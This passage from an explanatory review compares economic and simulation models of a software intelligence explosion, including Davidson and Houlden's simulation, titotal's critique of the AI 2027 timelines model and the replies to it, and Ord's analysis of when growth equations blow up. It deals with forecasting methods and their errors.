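A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a λ of 0.6 instead. Data from a period of steady growth cannot show which value is right, because they determine only the ratio r. A good estimate of r can show whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping r at 1.39 reduces ε from 0.39 to 0.17. If software starts out doubling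 every 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues cite, it then reaches infinity in the model after 39 months instead of 17.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from another. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. The true value may be higher, because the method ignores academic research, which probably grew more slowly.

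A larger difficulty is that in a software explosion AI labour multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. If labour accounts for a third of research input, only that third can grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, under a standard assumption about how labour and computing power combine, this divides every estimate of r by three and puts them all below 1. They want experiments to test the assumption, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results.

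### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Even if r starts above 1, it doesn't determine how much progress an explosion would bring. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate that by simulating a company that has fully automated its AI research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, and it gets no more chips. The outcome depends on three parameters.

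| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r when the simulation starts | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up relied partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied software progress would be about ten times faster. A simple economic calculation gave 15 times, and the median was set at 8 to be cautious.

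Davidson and Houlden reach their median r by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it, because better training produces more capable systems as well as cheaper ones, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer look for ideas that work only on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easiest ideas will already have been found. The reduction for computing power is only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's argument implies two-thirds. With the larger cut, the median would be near 0.5 and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by pointing out that past growth in computing power did not let companies run more of the most important experiments, those as large as the biggest training runs, because the biggest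 runs grew too.

The simulation advances one doubling of software at a time. By the paper's measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so with the median speed-up the first doubling takes eleven days. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress slows from then on.

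Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range. They included a fourth, less important parameter that describes how well researchers work in parallel. In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years' worth did. They round these figures to about 60 and 20 per cent and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

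The feedback loop adds little to those two figures, which are close to what the guess about the initial speed-up would give by itself. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so three years of progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. If progress held its initial speed for a year, with no feedback and no ceiling, any speed-up above six would be enough. About 60 per cent of the values in their range for the initial speed-up are above six, and about 17 per cent are above the twenty needed for ten years of progress. The loop matters more over short periods. In 41 per cent of runs, three years of progress happened within four months, about twice the share that a constant speed would produce.

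The ceiling is the weakest estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training their automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of a hundred. They then list seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying better-chosen material, and guess a multiplier for each. They put the product at between four and fourteen orders of magnitude, then lower the upper figure to ten in case they counted some gains twice.

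In an online discussion of the paper, one critic found no evidence in it, not even an informal argument, about the limits that determine how large the explosion would be. The critic also feared that casual readers would mistake the statistical apparatus for solid support. In reply, Davidson cited as evidence the paper's reasons for thinking that r may already be below 1, which would end the explosion early, and its comparison of AI training with human learning. He added that ten orders of magnitude is a large gain by the standards of machine learning so far. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess some of the multipliers, and he called those guesses particularly untrustworthy but still worth something. He agreed to add warnings about guesswork to the paper.

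Davidson's answer shows that the range was not arbitrary, but the critic is right that no measurement determines it. The guess matters more for some results than for others. Three years of progress is well below even the lowest ceiling, so the guess affects that figure only by changing how fast r declines. Ten years is inside the range, and the ceiling makes it impossible in four runs out of ten. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress will not be 30 times faster over a whole year without a major new paradigm, which follows directly from assuming the ceiling is at most 16 years away.

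### Feedback loops as products of elasticities

Davidson and Houlden start their main simulation after AI has taken over all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask how strong the loop is while people still do much of the work. They draw the process as a graph in which arrows connect variables such as research labour, algorithmic efficiency and AI capabilities. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one variable when another rises by one per cent.

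The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In the main loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. In a shorter loop, efficiency directly affects its own improvement, because past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier. The sum of the two strengths is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by one per cent. If the sum exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating even with no more staff or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding inputs.

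Jones's equation is a special case of the graph. Its shorter loop has a strength of 1 − β, and its main loop has a strength of λ when the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. The total is 1 + λ − β, or 1.39 with the values Chan and colleagues use. The graph is more flexible because its elasticities can change over time and a modeller can add arrows, such as one for AI revenue that pays for more chips.

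It also allows for AI improving unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only narrow capabilities need to feed back into AI research. Systems could therefore get rapidly better at writing efficient code, and perhaps at mathematics, while improving slowly at work where success is harder to check.

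Uneven progress can also stop a loop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would not quite double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts and think AI progress is likely to have them.

The test of whether the loop is already strong enough combines three estimates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. Capabilities are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research productivity enough to triple efficiency again. With r at about 1, that requires roughly tripling research effort, or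 about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point.

The third estimate, of how much productivity has actually risen, is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold.

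This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, while the condition concerns the latest point. If all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of them added 19 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort as a whole is now growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold higher.

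The calculation is still useful because it shows which data are missing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no figures on how AI companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They ask companies to publish this split, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Where controlled trials cost too much, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

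### More AI workers and better ones

Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a model with a single measure of research effort has the odd implication that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

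Tadepalli combines four estimates to get an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, puts the growth rate of research staff at 0.86, and divides the first by the second to get an r of 1.07 for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a set success rate. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives an r of 3.45 for capability. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle because its r is lower.

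When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A model whose central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold will give a figure near one half whenever the uncertainty is large. The more useful result is that learning the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. The four estimates of that rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases with the slowest growth, and occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

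### Which bottlenecks the equations contain

The four models leave out different things.

| Possible bottleneck | Chan and colleagues | Davidson and Houlden | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Computing power for experiments | no | yes | yes, strength unknown | no |
| Tasks that need people | no | no | yes, strength unknown | yes |
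| Training data | no | no | yes, strength unknown | no |
| Time for training runs | no | in one variant | no | no |
| A ceiling on software quality | no | yes, guessed | discussed, not estimated | no |

A "yes" in the table can hide a strong assumption. Davidson and Houlden include computing power for experiments but assume that extra AI labour can make up for any shortage of it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other. With one plausible setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Training time appears to matter less, since Davidson and Houlden's results hardly change when they require training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up.

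### Whether the growth can last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume a kind of growth they have not justified. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into the research.

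Growth equations already account for falling research productivity through β, and falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. Under Moore's Law, doubling every two years for 43 years gives about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of about five, higher than any of the central estimates for AI software. This figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, so it would be lower for labour alone. Even so, research in a field can become far less productive while r stays well above 1.

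Thorstad's point about duration is harder to answer. An explosion requires growth to stay fast while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and rapid growth today is weak evidence of that, as the population forecast of 1960 showed. He thinks such an unusual claim deserves little credence without strong evidence. He is mainly arguing against the idea that machines will be as far above the cleverest people as people are above mice, and the growth models predict much less than that. But even the tenfold faster pace that Chan and colleagues forecast requires r to stay at its estimated level throughout, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their estimate uses data from years when computing power was growing fast, which they acknowledge may have made r look too high. Of the four models, only Davidson and Houlden's has r decline steadily to zero as software improves, and they had to guess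 at what point it would reach zero.

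## The case for detailed simulations and the case against relying on them

The growth equations leave out most of what could speed up or slow down AI research, which makes them simple enough to check by hand. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, instead tries to include every factor it considers important, and guesses where it has no data. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The group released it with a computer simulation of when AI could replace a company's programmers. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. By June, a critic had gone through the simulation's code and found much of it unjustified.

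*AI Futures Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, introduces a later version of the simulation and concedes that only some of its inputs rest on data. It argues that forecasting AI requires weighing many considerations, and that a model forces the forecaster to do so openly. Readers who disagree with a guess can replace it on the project's website and see how far the date moves. Writing the guesses down also shows which arguments matter, because some inputs shift the date by years and others hardly at all. The group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone.

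### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predict the arrival of a superhuman coder. A company with such a system could use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizon trend:

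1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Guess the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central guess is ten years of human working time, within a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's is six weeks.
3. Estimate how long the next doubling will take. Both use 4.5 months, within a range of 2.5 to 9. METR's data gave seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole and 3.5 months from 2024 onward.
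4. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gives a 45 per cent chance that every doubling takes equally long, 45 per cent that each takes a tenth less time than the last, and 10 per cent that each takes a tenth more.
5. Add about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total, because AI speeds up research along the way. Lifland has better algorithms arriving 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists. The growth of computing power, which accounts for the other half of AI progress, does not speed up.
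7. Subtract about a month, because companies have better systems than they have released.

The computer draws most of these numbers at random from the forecaster's ranges, works out a date, and repeats this thousands of times. With Lifland's inputs, the median date was August 2027, and the middle 80 per cent of dates ran from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland put more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with an estimate of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. It then adds time for every skill that a superhuman coder needs but RE-Bench does not test. Forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method with their own numbers. The table gives everyone's median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

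| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
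| Median date of the simulation | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |

The group hoped to make this kind of comparison possible. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks, and two rows, feedback and "anything else", account for two-thirds of the overall difference between them. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, its account of its forecast, FutureSearch prefers this method to forecasts based on "vibes" because it uses data and lets people estimate each part separately. It also warns that working inside a framework makes it hard to consider every factor.

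A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that lists of gaps have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. *Comments on AI 2027* replies that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from full ability, although people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess. The "anything else" row is meant to cover such unforeseen gaps, but nobody had any data for it, and the estimates differ by a factor of five.

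### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

The critic who went through the code is a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The central objection concerns the accelerating curve in step 4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months however many doublings there are. The time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, even without the speed-up the simulation adds for AI doing research.

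| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if doublings take equally long | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 working months | 45 | 29 |
| 16.3 | 10 working years | 73 | 37 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 |

The formula doesn't include the starting ability. If the best AI of early 2025 could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, and the other inputs stayed the same, AI would need 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's ten-year target but would get there only eight months later. The target also has little effect, since raising it from ten years to 134,000 years adds just six months.

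The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, accepts the arithmetic but says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. Under that rule, an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would take about 16 years to complete its first doubling and about 160 years to reach infinity. The reply removes the absurd result, but it also shows that the date of infinity depends on just two numbers, the length of the first doubling and the 10 per cent. Either lengthening the first doubling to nine months, the top of the range, or cutting the 10 per cent to 5 moves infinity from 45 months away to 90.

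The original simulation varied the length of the first doubling but used exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating run. Titotal thought it extraordinary to leave such an influential number without any uncertainty. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland called the choice crude and said that 0.9 had seemed roughly reasonable. He had added uncertainty about it in May 2025, which moved the median by only a month. The number could still matter, because varying an input in both directions can widen a forecast a great deal without moving its median. Titotal also wanted a range for the starting horizon. The group called that plausible but expected it to make little difference.

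Titotal also asked why the curve should accelerate at all. One of the original arguments for acceleration was that companies had begun releasing their models sooner after finishing them. Titotal pointed out that this counts against acceleration, because if older models waited longer for release, the models' completion dates are further apart than their release dates, and real progress was slower than it looks. The group withdrew the argument and agreed that the faster doublings since 2024 are weak evidence.

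The group's main argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. The group adds that very long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take less new learning than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. Titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short exercises. The group now gives acceleration more weight, and Lifland puts it at about 90 per cent.

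Even if the argument about infinity is right, it establishes only how the curve ends. Time horizons could grow exponentially for many years and then shoot up, and the group admits that they might become enormous without ever becoming infinite. The argument also doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 per cent less progress than the last. Lifland later estimated how hard various jumps would be, without looking at what his answers meant for the curve. His estimates implied a reduction of 7 per cent per doubling between hours and weeks and 30 per cent between weeks and years, so no single percentage fits both ranges. The group kept a constant percentage, now 8 per cent in the median case, because it had found no better curve that was equally simple.

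### Running the simulation backwards

Titotal's complaint about weak empirical checks led to the discovery of an error. In step 6, the multiplier for AI's effect on research rises from 1.1 to 8.5, and the code made it grow by a constant factor for each month of progress. Extrapolating backwards from 1.1 gives a multiplier below 1 within about three months, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down in late 2024. Titotal's reconstruction put the multiplier at about 0.6 in 2022.

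Lifland had meant to apply the constant factor only to the part of the speed above 1, so that the gain from AI rose from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended rule gives a speed of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87, but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06, so the simulation exaggerated how much AI would help before it could replace programmers. Correcting this one mistake made the median date nine months later, and the group paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

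With the correction, the accelerating curve fits METR's past measurements much better, and the curve with a constant doubling time fits worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. It still thinks such backward tests should not count for too much, because METR's series has few points and combines three different sets of tasks. That caution is reasonable when choosing between curves, but the test was worth doing because it exposed a programming mistake that no argument about the future would have revealed.

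Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity before 2030 while the other gave a time horizon of a few months for that year. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and praised this part of the critique. Titotal argued that eleven points cannot support a model with nine or more inputs. The group replied that if it left out an important factor, it would have to adjust the result by intuition afterwards, which is harder for others to inspect. The group is right that an explicit input is easier to inspect and criticise, but adding one that nobody can measure does not make the forecast more accurate.

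### Where the explanation and the code differed

The published explanation of the benchmarks-and-gaps method shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI will match the best humans in 2026. The simulation instead used a range of dates entered by each forecaster, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first called the explanation a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in it did list the ranges. The group conceded that the text was unclear and corrected it, but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement. It also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and had remained mainly because the authors ran out of time.

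A graph on the AI 2027 website showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Members of the group later shared versions with new AI models added, as early signs that the forecast was on track. Titotal showed that the curve did not come from the simulation. According to the graph's caption, each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, whereas the simulation used 10 per cent. The group later found that the graph's code did not match the caption either, and apologised. It added that the simulation's typical curve rose more slowly in 2025, so the new models would have looked like stronger support on the correct graph. That may be so, but readers who took the comparison as a test of the simulation were mistaken.

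The group also accepted that its "exponential" option had a misleading name. Once AI begins to speed up research, even doublings that need equal amounts of progress take less and less time. The group has since added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

Another outside critic, Peter Johnson, prompted larger changes than titotal did. The biggest was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which by itself delayed the median of the time-horizon method by 13 months. New assumptions about how fast companies would hire researchers did not change that median. Altogether, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

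### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with a single simulation, which starts in 2012 so that anyone can compare its early years with what happened.

Its first stage, the automation of coding, ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The simulation still extends METR's trend to a guessed target, but it ties the time horizon to effective compute (the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) rather than to the date. Time horizons therefore grow more slowly if companies run short of chips or researchers, and faster if AI speeds up research. In the old simulation, AI that doubled researchers' speed would permanently double the pace of progress, but in the new one ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation.

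The second stage automates research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. It ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and makes the rest of the research staff unnecessary. The simulation separates taste from coding because faster coding soon stops helping when a company has a fixed stock of chips for experiments. Lifland told AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold in the model. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so he expects it to drive any very fast intelligence explosion.

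The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI that, at virtually every intellectual task, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. When software becomes ten times as efficient, better taste multiplies research effort by 10^M, and the next tenfold gain in efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^β. Progress accelerates through better taste alone if M is greater than β. This is the condition that r must exceed 1, with M in place of λ.

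With Lifland's median inputs, r is about 0.79, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of runs, the doublings get faster instead. Growth in the supply of chips can still sustain progress when r is below 1. The simulated takeoffs range from ones that take a few months to ones that stall until more chips arrive.

The model still relies on guesswork despite the extra detail. To estimate M, the group surveyed people about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's. It then assumed that AI will cross that range about as fast as it has crossed the human range in other skills. Kokotajlo writes in the AI Futures Project's post that he trusts the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding, though he knows of no single method he trusts more.

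### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Correcting every error in the model would not answer titotal's deeper objection. Titotal wrote that in physics, a model needs strong theoretical support or a successful test against data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. Titotal declined to offer a replacement, because another set of precise dates would only make people overconfident. Titotal advised planning for far more uncertainty than the simulation's wide ranges imply, and avoiding actions that would do great damage if the forecast turned out badly wrong.

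The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores predictions about AI because they are speculative is in effect betting that AI will not transform the profession soon. The group prefers combining a model with intuition to using intuition alone. It compares its work to war games in which American officers play out an invasion of Taiwan to prepare for a war they cannot predict.

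The group agrees with planning for extreme uncertainty but finds the advice incomplete. Someone who thought human-level AI was equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years would give it a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a decade. Someone equally unsure who gave even a little weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies would give it a much higher chance and plan differently.

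Someone who works on AI governance made a more practical defence, accepting titotal's technical points but disputing the advice. They argued that most people do nothing about AI, and that doing nothing is also a bet. The reactions to AI 2027 they found were hedges, such as saving less for a few years or putting off having children, though for some people a few years' delay means never having them. In policy work, there may be no plan that suits every date. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years should try to influence legislation now, while someone who expects it in thirty should first build up expertise, and a compromise could do badly in both cases. By the time a rigorous forecast exists, it could be too late to act. The defender conceded that false alarms might harm the field more than reacting late would, and that which is worse depends on the stakes in each case.

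These arguments show that people must act on uncertain beliefs, but not that a detailed model improves those beliefs. A commenter on titotal's critique gave two examples of models that may have been worse than no model. One was the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that Soviet output would overtake America's. The other was a paper on government debt that politicians across Europe used to justify spending cuts before other economists found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases, people trusted a weak argument more because it had numbers attached. Another commenter proposed using many simple models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the AI 2027 simulation very little weight among them.

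Publishing the code and inputs did help, because it let outsiders find mistakes that shifted the forecast by more than two years. Nobody could have checked Kokotajlo's intuition that way. The later model also led him to lengthen his forecast, though he still felt that automated coding was less than five years away. The group calls large corrections normal in a young field, and notes that fixing a few inputs in an earlier model of Davidson's moves its median from about 2040 to about 2030. That example supports titotal's case as much as the group's, because someone who reads such a model before critics have examined it can't know how large the next correction will be, or in which direction.

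How much harm an error in a model does depends on the decision. Corrections to the model lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30. Someone who would change plans at a 10 per cent chance had the same reason to do so before and after the corrections, and could have reached that conclusion from a rough argument, without a simulation. But a person who would act only if the chance were better than even would have acted in April 2025 because of the errors.

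## How much the choice of equation and measure decides the answer

The errors in the AI 2027 simulation were ordinary mistakes that a careful reader could find in the code. But even a model without mistakes can have a conclusion that depends on a choice its maker never tested. Modelers must choose the form of the growth equation, whether improvements take effect immediately, and which quantity counts as AI progress. Ord shows that choices like these can determine whether a model predicts singular growth before anyone has measured anything.

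### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Most growth equations for AI are power laws, with A raised to the power 1 + ε, and power laws offer nothing between exponential growth and singular growth. To find out whether this gap comes from feedback itself or only from power laws, Ord replaces the power with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

When A rises at the speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting value A₀ gives the time it takes to reach any higher level A₁:

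time to reach A₁ = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to A₁

If the time A takes to reach A₁ stays below some fixed limit however high A₁ is, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay positive all the way up, because otherwise A would stop rising. For a power law with a positive ε, the total time is 1/(εg), the formula that gives the date of 16.65 months.

One equation that outruns every exponential and still fails the blow-up condition is

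dA/dt = A log A

In a power law with ε at 0.39, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the logarithmic equation, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A is finite on every date even though its logarithm grows exponentially.

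The two shapes can be hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the growth rate starts at 0.154 a month and initially rises by 0.39 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in A. A power law with these properties has a growth rate of 0.154 × A^0.39. A logarithmic equation with the same properties, which is A log A in different units, has a growth rate of 0.154 × (1 + 0.39 log A). The table compares the two, starting from A = 1.

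| Months | A under the power law | A under the logarithmic equation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 16 | 4,100 | 63 |
| 16.65 | infinite | 82 |
| 24 | – | 3,900 |

The choice of equation matters even to a forecaster who ignores the infinity. Software becomes a thousand times better after 15.5 months under the power law and after about 22 months under the logarithmic equation. The growth rate rises tenfold after 15 months under the power law and after 38 months under the logarithmic equation. Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold acceleration therefore depends on the power law as well as on their estimates of λ and β.

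Ord gives an example in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with log A because they learn a little from one another, which makes total progress proportional to A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation two decades earlier, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

A critic could call the A log A form a coincidence, since multiplying it by A^0.01 makes growth reach infinity in finite time and multiplying it by A^(−0.01) eventually makes growth slower than exponential. Ord concedes that any tendency for researchers to duplicate work or for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of this narrow zone. But the zone looks narrow only if one assumes a power law and asks which exponent is likely, and nobody has shown that AI research follows a power law over the range that matters.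 Judging by differential equations alone, Ord would treat the logarithmic case as little more than an interesting footnote, and the stronger reason to doubt that growth becomes infinite is that feedback takes time.

### Feedback in steps

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so that any improvement in A immediately speeds up the next one. Real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. A smooth curve describes this well because the steps are so short. The time taken by one trip round the feedback loop is the generation time. In AI research, Ord notes, it may be seconds if an AI rewrites the software around itself, months if it designs better training for its successor, and decades if it must replace the machines that print chips.

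The difference shows up clearly in the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. The smooth solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and infinite at time 1. Now suppose that each loop takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end. The values are

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

At time 1, when the smooth solution is infinite, the stepwise one has reached 2. Its number of digits then roughly doubles with each step, which is far faster than exponential growth. But A is still finite after any number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount, even if that amount is e^A.

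Shorter steps bring the two versions closer together. If each loop takes a tenth of a unit of time and adds a tenth of A², A is only about 6 at time 1 but has passed 26 million by time 1.6. A no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows explosively, only slightly later.

For a stepwise process to reach infinity, the loops themselves must get shorter. Ord proves a theorem that states exactly what this takes. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

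- the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many loops fit before some date;
- the gains from all the loops add up without limit.

If the loop lengths have no finite total, only finitely many loops can finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite A. If the gains have a finite total, A cannot exceed that total, however many loops there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish before some date, and A exceeds every finite level by then.

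Yudkowsky's simulated engineers reached infinity because each generation took half as long as the last. The theorem requires less speedup than that. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out that the process still reaches infinity in finite time if the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, but not if it works only n times as fast. In the first case, all the generations together take about 1.64 times as long as the first one, while in the second the total time grows without limit.

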